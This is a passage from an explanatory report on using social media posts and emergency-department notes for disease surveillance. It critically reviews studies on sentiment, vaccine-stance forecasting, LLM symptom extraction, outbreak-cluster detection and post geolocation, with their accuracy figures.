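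Stassinos, Anderson and Züfle (2025) used COVID-19 tweets for a more local test in *Towards using Tweet sentiment for infectious disease detection*. They began with 57 million tweets that they could place in a US county and kept the 30 million from accounts that seemed to belong to individuals. They then compared average sentiment with new cases per 100,000 people in the same county and period, from February 2020 to March 2021. If outbreaks made people gloomy, the correlation would be clearly negative.

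| Sentiment tool | Type | Correlation with cases |
|---|---|---|
| TextBlob | Word list | −0.063 |
| TBCOV | Trained model | −0.057 |
| AFINN | Word list | −0.024 |
| VADER | Word list | +0.017 |

The strongest of these explains about 0.4% of the variation in cases, and the direction of the relationship differs between tools. All four results are highly statistically significant, but only because there are so many county-date pairs that almost any difference from zero would be.

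The overall figure combines larger correlations that partly cancel out. From March to early June 2020, counties with more cases had slightly more positive tweets. Stassinos and colleagues suggest that people in many counties with no cases were already gloomy about the epidemic elsewhere. From mid-June to mid-August, counties with more cases had more negative tweets, with a correlation of around −0.15. Over the whole period, mood tended to worsen as cases rose in the eastern United States but improve in the West.

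The researchers argue that sentiment could have served as an early warning in the places and months where it correlated strongly with cases. But a health department would have needed to know at the time whether negative sentiment went with more cases or fewer. Counties with more negative sentiment were likely to have fewer cases than more positive counties in the spring, but more by July. The main comparison also matches sentiment with cases in the same week, so any warning would be weak and would come from the delay in official reporting.

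The relationship can also disappear. Until May 2021, weekly sentiment in the study of American cities correlated with case numbers one to two weeks later. The study found no significant correlation after July, a period that included most of the Delta wave. A four-week average of sentiment correlated with cases throughout, but smoothing tends to raise correlations, and a four-week average reacts slowly, which is a drawback in an early-warning system.

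*Temporal Dynamics of Influenza-Associated Anxiety Symptom Linguistic Markers on Weibo (2023-2024)* (Ou, de Bruijn and Schulz, 2026) compared the weekly numbers of Weibo posts containing phrases for six anxiety symptoms, 106,440 posts in all, with the share of influenza tests that were positive. According to the abstract, the posts closely followed influenza activity, but the simple correlations don't support this. Posts about irritability (−0.41) and restlessness (−0.40) were less common when influenza was high, and posts about the other four symptoms had no significant correlation with it.

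After the researchers allowed for trends and delays, only posts about tiredness and poor concentration rose with influenza, most clearly one or two weeks later. Both are common symptoms of flu, so these posts may have tracked influenza because some of the people posting had it. In that case, the posts were reports of symptoms, and the anxiety was incidental.

### Concern and precautions

Mood is more useful to an agency that wants to know what people are worried about or how they are likely to behave. In *The Use of Twitter to Track Levels of Disease Activity*, Signorini, Segre and Polgreen (2011) set out to track public concern about swine flu and the amount of disease as separate aims. Counting worried posts separately could also show an agency when its classifier might be mistaking them for reports of illness, as the Weibo influenza model often did.

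The World Health Organization built a system for this purpose, called EARS, during the COVID-19 pandemic. White, Gombert and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Using Machine Learning Technology (Early Artificial Intelligence–Supported Response With Social Listening Platform)*. EARS collected 215 million public posts between December 2020 and February 2022, and its pilot covered 30 countries and nine languages. Software sorted the posts into 41 categories under five topics: the cause of the virus, the illness, treatment, public-health measures, and information or misinformation. Analysts could see which topics were growing in a country and what questions people were asking.

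EARS avoided the weakest step in inferring disease from sentiment, which is estimating how many people are infected. Its data still came from an unrepresentative set of users. Most of it was from Twitter, and White and colleagues warn that women are underrepresented in many countries. The team left out retweets so that one viral opinion would not outweigh the others. An agency could use a rise in questions about vaccine side effects to decide what to explain in its next announcement, even without knowing exactly how many people share the worry.

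Posts about precautions relate more directly to disease than posts about mood do. Collier, Nguyen and Nguyen (2011), in *OMG U got flu?*, trained classifiers to find tweets about avoiding other people, washing hands, taking medicine or getting vaccinated, and wearing masks. They ran the classifiers on tweets from 12 weeks of the 2009–10 swine flu pandemic. All the types except mask-wearing, combined, had a rank correlation of 0.68 with laboratory-confirmed cases in the United States, about the same as the 0.66 for tweets from people who said they had flu.

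Confirmed cases fell from 2,715 to 290 a week over this period, so the correlation mostly reflects two declining series. Collier and colleagues found no evidence that the tweets predicted a rise. They also found no tweets about wearing a mask, but the classifier may have missed them, since it had caught only 6% of such tweets in testing.

### Vaccine refusal

Attitudes to vaccines have the clearest link to future outbreaks, because measles can spread widely again once fewer than about 95% of people are immune. The main national surveys or data collections on vaccination take place every year in the United States and England and every two years in Canada, but social media could show a change in attitudes within days.

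Measuring those attitudes requires a classifier for stance, meaning which side the author is on. Tone is a poor substitute because someone who wants a vaccine can still write a negative post, such as "Furious that the clinic has run out of measles jabs".

He and Bauch (2025), in *Forecasting infectious disease outbreak risks from vaccine sentiments on social media*, looked for signs that support for vaccination was about to collapse. They built on *Critical dynamics in population vaccinating behavior* (Pananos and colleagues, 2017), which treated vaccination as a system with a tipping point. People copy those around them, so support can hold steady for years while doubts grow, then drop quickly. As the tipping point approaches, small disturbances shift support further and take longer to fade. In daily tweet counts, the equivalent signs are larger swings (higher variance) and a closer resemblance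 between one day and the next (higher autocorrelation).

Real examples of such a collapse are too few to train a neural network, so He and Bauch, at the University of Waterloo in Canada, simulated them. Their model combines the spread of measles with people imitating each other's vaccination choices. He (2025), in *Heterogeneity and homophily in coupled behavior-disease dynamics*, the doctoral thesis that includes this work, gives the number of pro-vaccine posts as roughly proportional to

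c·x(1 − x) + τ·I

plus random noise. Here x is the share of social-media users who support vaccination, I is the share of the population infected, and c and τ set the weight of each part. The first part grows as opinion becomes more divided. If support falls from 99% to 90%, x(1 − x) rises from 0.0099 to 0.09, about nine times as much. Perhaps surprisingly, then, the model treats a surge in *pro*-vaccine posts as a possible sign of trouble, because supporters speak up when others begin to doubt.

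The researchers He and Bauch trained two networks on 20,000 simulated series, half of which were heading for a collapse. They then applied the networks to real English-language tweets containing "measles" or "MMR" (the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine). The test covered four places that later had outbreaks and four countries with mandatory vaccination and few cases.

| Place | Outbreak | Tweets collected | Warning from the networks |
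|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Washington | Yes | More | Yes |
| British Columbia | Yes | Few | None from one network; the other rose to about 55%, then fell to zero |
| Singapore, Mexico, Argentina, Brazil | No | Few | No |

The networks gave a clear warning before three of the four outbreaks and raised no false alarms, which looks promising. However, they gave clear warnings only where there were more tweets, so the result might partly reflect the amount of data. English-language tweets are also a particularly poor guide to opinion in Mexico, Argentina and Brazil. The simpler variance measure rose before all four outbreaks, including the one in British Columbia that the networks missed. It stayed much lower in the comparison countries, but variance also tends to be higher where people tweet more.

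The stance classifier adds another uncertainty. In a test on equal numbers of pro-vaccine, anti-vaccine and neutral tweets, it found 94% of the pro-vaccine ones, but only 72% of the tweets it labelled pro-vaccine were correctly labelled. The published figures imply that it counted roughly a fifth of neutral tweets, a category that includes news reports, as support for vaccination. News of an outbreak elsewhere could therefore raise the pro-vaccine count with no change in local opinion. All four comparison countries had a burst of discussion in early 2015, after the measles outbreak at Disneyland in California.

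A correct warning would identify a population where measles could spread if it arrived, but it would not give the date of an outbreak, which also depends on someone bringing the virus in. In the University of Waterloo's *Predicting disease outbreaks using social media*, Chris Bauch likewise describes the goal as a tool for officials to monitor which populations are most at risk of a tipping point. A more convincing test would include places with plenty of English-language tweets, stable vaccination rates and no outbreak, to see whether the networks show no warning signs there.

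## How well can software read emergency-department notes?

Software that reads emergency-department notes has to identify the symptoms a patient has today from text that busy staff write for colleagues who know the same shorthand. This is harder than working out whether the patient is ill, which the software rarely has to do because the patient has come to the department and a nurse has written down why.

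### What staff write, and when

One visit produces several pieces of text, and the fuller ones generally come later.

| Text | When it is available | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Chief complaint | On arrival | A few words on why the patient came |
| Triage text | Minutes after arrival | The nurse's short assessment, with symptoms, some medical history and perhaps a temperature |
| Full clinical note | During and after the visit | History, examination, test results, the doctor's reasoning and advice to the patient |
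| Diagnosis code | At the end of the visit, or days later | A standard code for each diagnosis, with no detail |

Khademi, Palmer and colleagues (2024) report in *Near Real-Time Syndromic Surveillance of Emergency Department Triage Texts* that the health department of Victoria, Australia, receives most triage text within 5 to 15 minutes of the nurse's assessment. Staff could follow up a suspicious case while the patient is still in the building. Billing data, which contain confirmed diagnoses, often take a year or more to become available, according to *Utility of a near real-time emergency department syndromic surveillance system*.

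During the 2003 Rugby World Cup, 12 of the 49 emergency departments in the Sydney area sent a surveillance system both the nurse's free text and the doctor's provisional diagnosis codes (Muscatello, Churches and colleagues, 2005, *An automated, broad-based, near real-time public health surveillance system*).

The chief complaint recorded on arrival and the diagnosis coded at discharge don't always indicate the same syndrome. In *The National Capitol Region's Emergency Department Syndromic Surveillance System*, Begier, Sockwell and colleagues (2003) classified 3,919 visits to two Washington-area hospitals, first by chief complaint and then by discharge diagnosis. The overall kappa was 0.639, which is fairly good agreement, but it was 0.085 for neurological syndromes and 0.105 for sepsis, hardly better than chance. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and a patient who has it may arrive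 complaining only of weakness or confusion.

The code isn't necessarily more accurate than the note. Khademi and colleagues point out that hospitals sometimes choose codes for financial reasons, or code the underlying cause and leave out the symptom. For example, a child who has a seizure during an ear infection might get a code only for the infection.

### A difficult note

This invented note combines a triage assessment with the advice the patient received on leaving:

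"58M BIBA. 2/7 prod coguh, SOB. N+ V-. Denies fever. T 38.4 o/a. PMHx pneumonia 2019. Mother had TB. ?flu. Return if rash, chest pain or vomiting."

In plain English, a 58-year-old man came by ambulance after two days of productive cough and shortness of breath. He feels sick but has not vomited. He says he has no fever, but his temperature on arrival was 38.4°C.

| In the note | What makes it hard |
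|---|---|
| "coguh" | A misspelling of the main symptom |
| "N+ V-" | Two symptoms in two letters, one present and one absent |
| "Denies fever. T 38.4" | The patient and the thermometer disagree |
| "PMHx pneumonia 2019" | Past illness |
| "Mother had TB" | Family history |
| "?flu" | A suspicion, not a diagnosis |
| "Return if rash, chest pain or vomiting" | Standard advice that a template copies into many notes |

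A simple search of this note would find pneumonia, TB, rash, chest pain and vomiting, none of which the man appears to have. A search for "cough" would find nothing.

Abbreviations can also change meaning with the patient. Khademi and colleagues give the example of "NVD", which usually means nausea, vomiting and diarrhoea but in a maternity patient means normal vaginal delivery. "CP" can be chest pain or cerebral palsy. Longer notes may also record a diagnosis that the doctor later abandoned. Martinez and colleagues describe a rule-based program for finding pneumonia that became less precise on discharge summaries from a second health system, partly because some summaries included an initial diagnosis that had turned out to be wrong.

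Even a perfect reader would need a rule to decide whether the man's case counts as fever. In *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms*, a Dutch study, Schipper, Belgers and colleagues (2026) told an LLM to answer "yes" for a temperature of 38°C or higher and "no" for "no fever". Both instructions apply to this note, and they give opposite answers. The Australian team counted a fever that parents had noticed at home, even if the child's temperature was normal at the hospital.

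### Keywords against a trained classifier

The team in Melbourne wanted to detect febrile convulsions, seizures that fever triggers in young children. Most come from ordinary infections, but vaccines occasionally cause them. In 2010, cases rose among Australian children after the new season's influenza vaccine came out, and reports reached the authorities late. Detecting the seizures faster might reveal a similar problem sooner.

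Khademi and colleagues first wrote a keyword query that selected any triage text containing both a sign of fever, such as "febrile" or a number from 37.6 to 43, and a sign of a seizure, such as "convul" or "tonic". For comparison, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. A physician with emergency experience labelled 15,447 texts for training, and only 1,032 of them described a febrile convulsion.

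They tested both methods on 3,200 other texts, 432 of them genuine cases.

| Method | Cases found | Cases missed | False positives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword query | 429 | 3 | 216 | 66.5% | 99.3% |
| RoBERTa, trained on 2,059 texts | 429 | 3 | 223 | 65.8% | 99.3% |
| RoBERTa, trained on 5,567 texts | 420 | 12 | 60 | 87.5% | 97.2% |

With the smaller training set, the language model was no better than the query. The researchers had run out of genuine cases, so they used an older text generator, GPT-2, to write 1,582 artificial ones. This let them add more real negative texts without unbalancing the training set. False positives then fell from 223 to 73, and adding another 112 examples of seizures without a febrile convulsion reduced them to 60. The researchers added the artificial cases and most of the extra negatives at the same time, so it isn't clear how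 much each contributed.

The query's mistakes show why rules are hard to maintain. It read times of day, the length of a seizure and a child's weight as temperatures. It also counted past seizures and a brother's seizure. The team tried adding rules for negation and medical history, but these removed too many genuine cases along with the false ones.

In five months of live use, the classifier flagged 749 visits by young children and left 75,543 unflagged. The researchers checked 125 of each. Six of the 125 flagged visits were errors, a precision of 95%, which is impressive when only about 1% of visits are flagged. The reported recall of 97.5% is less reliable. Three of the 125 unflagged visits were genuine cases, but the researchers had drawn that sample from texts that mentioned "febrile", "seizure" or "convulsion". If 5,000 of the unflagged texts contained such a word, the same error rate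 would mean about 120 missed cases and a recall of roughly 86%, though three errors are too few to estimate recall reliably.

One of the smaller models in the study, a neural network, took up 14 megabytes and ran at least ten times faster than the language model. Its F1 score was 0.899, compared with 0.921 for the language model. A health department that monitors dozens of syndromes at once might reasonably accept the lower score in exchange for a smaller, faster model.

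### LLMs that need only instructions

An LLM can look for a new disease using only a description, without the new set of labelled notes that a trained classifier would need. In the multicentre study, McMurry and colleagues had four LLMs look for 11 symptoms of respiratory infection, including cough, fever and loss of smell, without giving them any labelled examples. All the notes came from patients with a COVID-19 diagnosis. They chose instructions for each model using 103 notes from Boston Children's Hospital, then tested the models on another 202 notes from that hospital and tested GPT-4 on 308 notes from 21 emergency departments in Indiana.

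| Method | F1, Boston | F1, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.4% | 94.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.0% | Not tested |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 83.5% | Not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 81.7% | Not tested |
| Diagnosis codes | 45.1% | 26.9% |

The Indiana result is probably the most useful one for surveillance, because GPT-4 handled notes from 21 unfamiliar departments, whose patients included adults, without adjustment. Older software often needs adjusting at each new hospital because staff use different templates and abbreviations.

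The comparison with codes is a little unfair, because a doctor who has diagnosed COVID-19 has little reason to add a code for cough. An agency counting COVID-19 cases could use the COVID-19 code, so symptoms in the text matter more when nobody has made a diagnosis yet. The LLMs may also have had easier notes than usual, because the team picked the notes with an older program, cTAKES, which would miss symptoms in unfamiliar wording.

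More detailed instructions did not always help. The longest of the five versions included every rule the human readers used, but it was not the best for any of the four models. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did best with the shortest. All four models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently.

In the Dutch study, explaining local shorthand did help. Schipper and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B, a fairly small open model that can run on a laptop, to look for 16 signs and symptoms in reports on patients with acute abdominal pain. With basic instructions, it found 67% of the patients with nausea in 100 development reports. After they added an explanation of "N+ V-" and clarified a few other points, it found 94%.

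On 236 other reports, the model's average accuracy across all 16 items was 92.9%. Two emergency physicians did slightly better, scoring 96.1% and 95.1% against the same reference labels, which two researchers had produced. The reports concerned abdominal pain rather than outbreaks, and all came from one hospital.

The choice of model can matter much more than the instructions it is given. *The Performance of Large Language Models in Extracting Intestinal Symptoms* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) compared 12 open models on 1,000 chief complaints from clinics in Wuhan, China. The models ran locally, which kept the records on a closed network. The test covered six symptoms: diarrhoea, vomiting, abdominal pain, fever, nausea and rash. The complaints came from outpatients rather than emergency patients, but the text is similar, for example "fever for 2 days, diarrhea three times per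 day with sticky stool".

Each model received three versions of the instructions. The table gives the range of F1 scores, averaged over the six symptoms, for half of the models. The number after each model's name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.

| Model | F1 | Seconds per record |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8b | 0.78–0.89 | 3.6–8.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7b | 0.63–0.85 | 1.4–1.6 |
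| Gemma3 12b | 0.63–0.77 | 0.3–1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14b | 0.63–0.73 | 7.1–19.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8b | 0.35–0.40 | 4.3–11.7 |
| Llama2-Chinese 7b | 0.00–0.11 | 2.7–13.9 |

A model that scored zero may still have understood "diarrhoea". The models had to answer in a fixed computer-readable format, and Zhang and colleagues counted an unreadable answer as "no symptoms", so a model that ignored the format would score zero even if it had identified every symptom. In live use, a formatting failure would be just as bad as a failure to understand, because a health department could mistake it for an absence of illness.

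Speed is another constraint. The Wuhan platform held about 168 million outpatient records from three years, or 153,000 a day. At 3.6 seconds each, the best-scoring setup would need more than six days to read one day's records on the study's computer. Before drawing their sample, the researchers used keywords to select complaints that might involve intestinal symptoms. A live system could save time this way, but it would miss complaints that didn't contain the keywords. The study also compared LLMs only with one another, and a good word list might do nearly as well on such short, direct texts.

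### Looking for bird flu

LLMs may be more useful for finding details that have no code and no standard wording. Kotz (2025) describes an example in *Generative AI Uncovers Undetected Bird Flu Exposure Risks in Maryland Emergency Departments*, a news release from the University of Maryland School of Medicine. H5N1 bird flu had been spreading among American poultry and dairy cattle, and the United States had confirmed 70 human cases by mid-2025. The early symptoms of H5N1 resemble those of seasonal flu or conjunctivitis, so contact with animals is one of the few clues a doctor has.

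The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo read the notes of adults who came to the university's emergency departments in 2024 with a respiratory illness or conjunctivitis. It looked for high-risk exposures, such as work as a butcher or on a farm with livestock. Research staff then reviewed the notes it flagged.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Visits searched | 13,494 |
| Notes the model flagged | 76 |
| Recent, relevant exposures that staff confirmed | 14 |
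| Patients among those 14 with an H5N1 test | 0 |

Only 18% of the flagged notes were relevant, but reviewing them took staff just 26 minutes, or about 20 seconds per note. The model cost 3 cents a note, roughly $405 for all 13,494 notes and $29 for each of the 14 relevant exposures. A precision of 18% seems quite acceptable at that price, since someone would otherwise have to read every note to find those 14.

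In an earlier test on 10,000 visits from 2022 and 2023, the model's precision was 90%, but it had the easier task of finding notes that mentioned contact with any animal. Flagging a note about a dog would be correct in that test but a false positive in a search for bird flu, and the model did flag some patients for contact with dogs.

The same test gave a negative predictive value of 98%, meaning that 98% of the notes the model did not flag had no mention of animals. At that rate, about 270 of the 13,418 unflagged notes from 2024 would mention animals, far more than the model flagged. Most would probably concern pets, and the error rate may have been different in 2024. But with only 14 relevant exposures in the whole collection, even a few missed ones would matter.

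The 14 patients had been exposed to animals that can carry H5N1. Nobody knows whether any of them had caught it, because the search took place after their visits, when it was too late to test them. The researchers hope to run the model during visits, so that a doctor could order a test or isolate the patient.

A live system would still depend on what staff write down. Most of the exposures were recorded incidentally, when someone noted the patient's job. If nobody asks about animals, the note for a patient who keeps hens looks the same as the note for one who never goes near an animal. The figure of 14 is therefore a minimum, and it probably over-represents people exposed through their work. In the Dutch study, the model also had to answer "no" when a report did not mention a symptom. This may be sensible for nausea in a patient with abdominal pain, because doctors usually ask about it, but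 it is a poor rule for contact with poultry. Routinely asking patients about contact with animals at triage might find more exposures than using a better model would.

### Finding a syndrome that nobody has defined

All these methods need someone to decide in advance what to look for. A new disease or an unusual poisoning may not fit any existing category. Software can look for the unexpected by counting words and flagging those that suddenly become common, but typing errors and new abbreviations tend to cause many false alarms.

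*Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats* (Nobles, Lall and colleagues, 2022) describes a more elaborate system, multidimensional semantic scan (MUSES), which New York City's health department helped to develop and test. MUSES analyses chief complaints using topic modelling, a method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. One topic might give high probabilities to "vomiting", "nausea" and "diarrhea", although nobody has specified that these words are related.

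MUSES first learns a set of topics from past complaints, usually 25, and keeps them fixed. Every hour it learns a second set, usually also 25, from the latest three hours of complaints. The old topics account for most ordinary complaints, such as a cough or a sprained ankle, so the new topics mostly pick up words that have not appeared before, or familiar words in unfamiliar combinations.

The next step is to look for clusters. The software assigns each complaint to its most probable topic and counts the complaints in many different groups of patients. A group might be women aged 20 to 40 who arrived at one hospital within two hours and whose complaints belong to new topic 7. Each group receives a score:

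F = C × ln(C/B) + B − C, if C is greater than B; otherwise 0

C is the number of cases in the group, and B is the number expected based on the previous 28 days. Nine cases against an expected 0.5 give a score of 17.5. Sixty cases against an expected 50 give only 0.9, although the excess is larger. With so many groups, some will have high scores by chance, so the software repeats the search on randomised data to see how high a score chance alone can produce.

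The researchers ran MUSES on more than 28 million visits to 53 New York hospitals between 2010 and 2016. They also ran a system that scored individual words in the same way. City epidemiologists rated the 500 highest-scoring clusters from each system, without knowing which system had found them. They judged 320 of the MUSES clusters and 246 of the word-based system's clusters to be meaningful groups of cases.

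Of the top 200 clusters from MUSES, the epidemiologists considered 26 highly relevant to public health, compared with 17 for the word-based system. Another 102 were meaningful but of no use to the department, including 28 groups of people involved in motor accidents. The test also gave MUSES a little hindsight, because it had learned its fixed topics from a sample of all the years under study, including data from after the clusters it was detecting.

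One detected cluster was nine people who had drunk tainted coffee, and others involved exposure to meningitis or carbon monoxide. After Hurricane Sandy in October 2012, the clusters changed over the week from falls and breathing trouble to anxiety and depression, and then to patients who needed dialysis or methadone because their usual clinics had closed. Epidemiologists reading the data themselves had noticed this last change at the time. Few of these events are outbreaks of infection, but nobody can know in advance what the next unusual event will be.

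A second version let the epidemiologists mark topics to monitor or ignore. Over nine months of records from 2016, it found 49 highly relevant clusters, compared with 32 for the version without feedback. It showed three clusters that resembled ones they had already told it to ignore, while the version without feedback showed 78. The epidemiologists rated the top five clusters for each day, so even with feedback they reviewed roughly 27 clusters for each highly relevant one.

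COVID-19 was a harder test because many other illnesses share its common symptoms. Nobles and colleagues later ran the system on New York records from March to June 2020. Of the 33 highest-scoring clusters, 29 fell between 18 March and 5 April and were probably COVID-19. Only ten of those 29 contained words such as "covid" or "coronavirus", so the system was not relying only on the disease's name.

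The city had confirmed its first case on 1 March, 17 days before the first clear cluster on the list, so it seems generous of Martinez and colleagues to describe this as identifying COVID-19 clusters at an early stage. Smaller clusters may have appeared earlier with lower scores, but the developers expect the system to be weak at detecting a small outbreak with common symptoms, because it will assign many of the cases to old topics. They recommend using it in addition to ordinary syndromic surveillance, which is better at detecting a rise in cough and fever.

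Another approach might work better for a disease with familiar symptoms. Martinez and colleagues summarise a system that estimates how many patients have each known disease, then checks whether those diseases can explain the day's symptoms. The system marks a day as unusual if its probability, judged against the previous 60 days, is below 1%. Three or four days a year would meet that threshold by chance, so the warning sign is several unusual days in a row. In past records, the method detected an outbreak of enterovirus D68, a respiratory virus, that the CDC had also found.

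Research of this kind is scarce. In *Advocating the potential of artificial intelligence for syndrome discovery*, Gomes Ferreira, Anžel and colleagues (2026) found 15 studies that used AI to define or recognise syndromes in clinical data. Only two, including the one on MUSES, looked for syndromes that nobody had specified. None of the 15 studies had public data, so it is hard to compare methods on the same records.

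LLMs could give such systems better data than chief complaints do. In *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models*, Pak, Kanjilal and colleagues (2025) used them to extract symptoms from the admission notes of 104,248 patients with possible infections, about as accurately as physicians did. A clustering program then sorted the patients into seven syndromes, which were related to the source of infection and the risk of death. These syndromes came from a large collection of past patients. To detect a new disease, a system would have to repeat the process on each day's notes and recognise a new group, perhaps while it still contained only a few people.

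## How accurately can an illness be placed on the map and in time?

A few patients with the same unusual symptoms are more worrying if they live near one another and fell ill in the same week. The data rarely record this directly. A post shows when it was sent and perhaps names a city, and a hospital record shows when and where the patient sought help. Analysts have to infer from these where and when people caught the disease. Mistakes can scatter a real cluster across the map or create a false one.

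### Where a post comes from

The most direct clue to location is a geotag, but on Twitter (now X) it usually names only a city. In *Changes in Tweet Geolocation over Time*, Zhang, DeLucia and Dredze (2022) examined 5.7 million tweets from 2013 to 2021 and found that 83% of place tags were for cities and fewer than 1% for anything as small as a neighbourhood or a business. The share of tweets with a place tag fell from 2% in 2014 to 0.5% in 2021. Exact coordinates have almost disappeared. In *Changes in Twitter geolocations*, Kruspe, Rode-Hasinger and colleagues (2021) report that Twitter removed the option to share them in mid-2019, and they suspect that many of the earlier coordinates weren't the user's GPS position.

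Profile text is far more common. About 60% of the tweets in the 2013–2021 sample came from accounts with text in the location field. This text is usually a home town, which may be out of date, and is sometimes a joke.

Places named in the post itself are harder to interpret. An invented example is "flu ruined our last day in Rome. home to Leeds tomorrow, hope mum in Cardiff doesn't catch it". The author is in Rome, lives in Leeds and may have caught the flu in either place, while Cardiff is irrelevant unless the mother falls ill. *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* (Li, 2026) adds that many towns share a name, such as Springfield. Restaurant reviews are easier to locate because the website links each one to a business. If the author blames the food, the restaurant is the suspected place of infection, even if they wrote the review at home.

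An IP address identifies the internet connection a device is using and gives a rough location. The platform has this address, but researchers normally don't. The location can be in the wrong country if the user is using a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another place.

| Platform | Location information that outsiders can see |
|---|---|
| X | An optional place tag, free text in the profile and, since November 2025, the country or region where the account is based |
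| Reddit | No location field, but people name places in posts and join communities for particular cities |
| Bluesky | No location field, though some users mention a place in their biography or posts |
| Weibo | Optional check-ins with coordinates, a place in the profile, and the province of the network address (or the country, for users abroad) |

*Not in My Backyard* (2025) reports that fewer than 1% of posts in a 2025 sample from X had GPS coordinates. Weibo's province labels cover many more posts, but Guangdong, the province in the Weibo influenza study, has more than 120 million people, so an outbreak in one of its cities could easily go unnoticed in the provincial total.

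### How Carmen places a tweet

Carmen is a free program that researchers at Johns Hopkins University wrote to locate tweets quickly without analysing what they say. Dredze, Paul and colleagues (2013), in *Carmen*, describe three steps:

1. If the tweet has a place tag, Carmen looks up the city, state and country in its database.
2. If the tweet has coordinates but no place tag, Carmen looks for a place in the database within 25 miles.
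3. Otherwise, Carmen turns to the profile. It strips out punctuation and extra spaces, checks whether the word after a comma is a state or country, and compares the text with a list of known names. "NYC" and "New York City" lead to the same entry. "Candy Land" matches nothing, so the tweet gets no location.

The team built the list of names by collecting common profile locations from several million tweets, removing spurious ones such as "Neverland", and looking up the rest with an online map service. They found nicknames by checking which users talked to each other. Users who listed "bmore" as their location often exchanged messages with users who listed "baltimore", so Carmen treats the two as the same place.

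The team ran Carmen on 43.7 million tweets from March 2013. It located 22% of them, and about 96% of those locations came from profiles. To test how reliable the profiles were, the team took 56,167 tweets with a place tag or coordinates, located them from the profile alone, and compared the results with the tags or coordinates. Carmen found a location for 44% of these tweets, and the table shows how often it was right.

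| Test | Correct |
|---|---|
| Right country | 91% |
| Right state and country | 65% |
| Within 25 miles | 55% |
| Within 100 miles | 66% |
| Within 250 miles | 75% |

Some of these errors are less serious than they look. If a profile says only "United States", Carmen places the user at the centre of the country, far from most Americans. Other errors are real, because people travel while their profiles still show their home town. The test may also be unrepresentative, since people who geotag their tweets may be more willing than others to give a true location in their profile.

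In *National and Local Influenza Surveillance through Twitter*, Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze (2013) used Carmen to track the 2012–13 flu season, and their weekly counts closely followed official figures. Carmen again located 22% of the tweets. Its accuracy was 92% for the United States and 61% for New York City. The 61% is generous because the test allowed errors of up to 50 miles, enough to include parts of New Jersey and Connecticut.

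Rough locations can still be very useful for separating countries. In 2009, when swine flu followed different courses in Britain and the United States, tweets that Carmen placed in the UK correlated at 0.88 with British flu figures, compared with 0.51 for all tweets. In the mild 2011–12 season, the UK tweets correlated slightly less well than all tweets (0.51 against 0.60). Dredze and colleagues think a larger set of tweets from the wrong countries may be better than a very small set from the right one.

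Zhang and colleagues tested Carmen on 15.3 million place-tagged tweets from around the world. It located 80–90% of those from 2013 and 2014 but fewer than 20% of those posted after 2018, probably because exact coordinates had become so rare. They also built a version with 73,921 places instead of 7,041, which raised the share of tweets located outside the United States from 33% to 43%. The city was correct for only 19% of tweets there, compared with 54% in the United States. The new database leaves out towns with fewer than 15,000 people, partly to protect privacy, so an outbreak in a small town may be assigned to a nearby city or missed.

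### Newer methods and their errors

Later programs also learn from the wording of a post, such as dialect, local slang or the name of a sports team. In *Predicting the Geolocation of Tweets Using transformer models on Customized Data*, Lutsai and Lampert (2023) fine-tuned the language model BERT on geotagged tweets from 2020 to 2022 to predict latitude and longitude. They tested it on 300,000 tweets from 226 countries and territories.

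| Information given to the model | Median error | Mean error | Within 161 km (100 miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet text only | 136 km | 1,845 km | 52% |
| Tweet text and author's profile | 29 km | 551 km | 79% |

The mean error is much larger than the median because some predictions are on the wrong continent. On an outbreak map, each of these large errors removes a case from the right place and adds it to the wrong one. Another version of the model had a median error of only 3.3 km for Great Britain, but the researchers had trained and tested it only on tweets from Britain, France and Canada.

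The model predicts a location even if the text contains no clue. Lutsai and Lampert tested two versions of it on a sentence about the CIA and FBI tracking people. Both predictions were in the United States, but they were up to 2,000 km apart. On a map, they would look the same as predictions based on clear clues.

LLMs are good at working out which place a name refers to. Hu and Kersten's *Toponym resolution leveraging lightweight and open-source large language models and geo-knowledge* reports that a method based on Mistral, a small open model, came within 161 km of the right place 91% of the time. *RACCOON* (2025), a similar system for news articles, has a population-related bias, which could matter if it assigned cases in a small town to a bigger one with the same name. These tests measure whether the software found the place the text mentions, which may not be where the author is.

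Even with an LLM, it may not be possible to locate most users. *Beyond the "Truth"* (2026) assigned only 34% of 190,445 Truth Social users to US states, using GPT-4o mini to interpret typing errors and nicknames. *Not in My Backyard* reports a location for about 80% of X users in its sample, using profiles first, then places in posts, then friends' locations. The higher figure isn't necessarily better, because friends' locations may be less reliable. *Beyond the "Truth"* also used them as a last resort, but gave them a confidence score of only 0.1, compared with 1.0 for profile data.

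Li recommends locating posts only to the city or county in most cases, because even an advanced LLM cannot recover a location that the post gives no evidence for. Photographs can provide that evidence. In *From Pixels to Places* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro had a median error of 4.2 km on one set of images. In *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), it placed 49% of the images within 1 km, though many of its other estimates were far off. However, people who post about a fever seldom include a photograph of their surroundings.

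### When the numbers get small

Even if every post's location is known exactly, a detailed map needs enough posts. Broniatowski and colleagues found 4,800 tweets reporting flu in New York City between 30 September 2012 and 31 May 2013. That is about 137 a week, or about 27 a week per borough if they were split equally among the five.

Counts like these vary by chance. If people post independently, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the expected count. For an average of 27 tweets a week, that is 5.2, so about 95% of weekly counts should fall within two standard deviations, or 10 tweets, of the average. A borough's count could therefore range from 17 to 37, nearly 40% either way, with no change in the amount of flu.

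| Area | Average tweets per week | Chance variation (two standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,990 | ±109 (4%) |
| New York City | 137 | ±23 (17%) |
| Average borough | 27 | ±10 (38%) |
| Staten Island, with about 6% of the city's people | 8 | ±6 (71%) |

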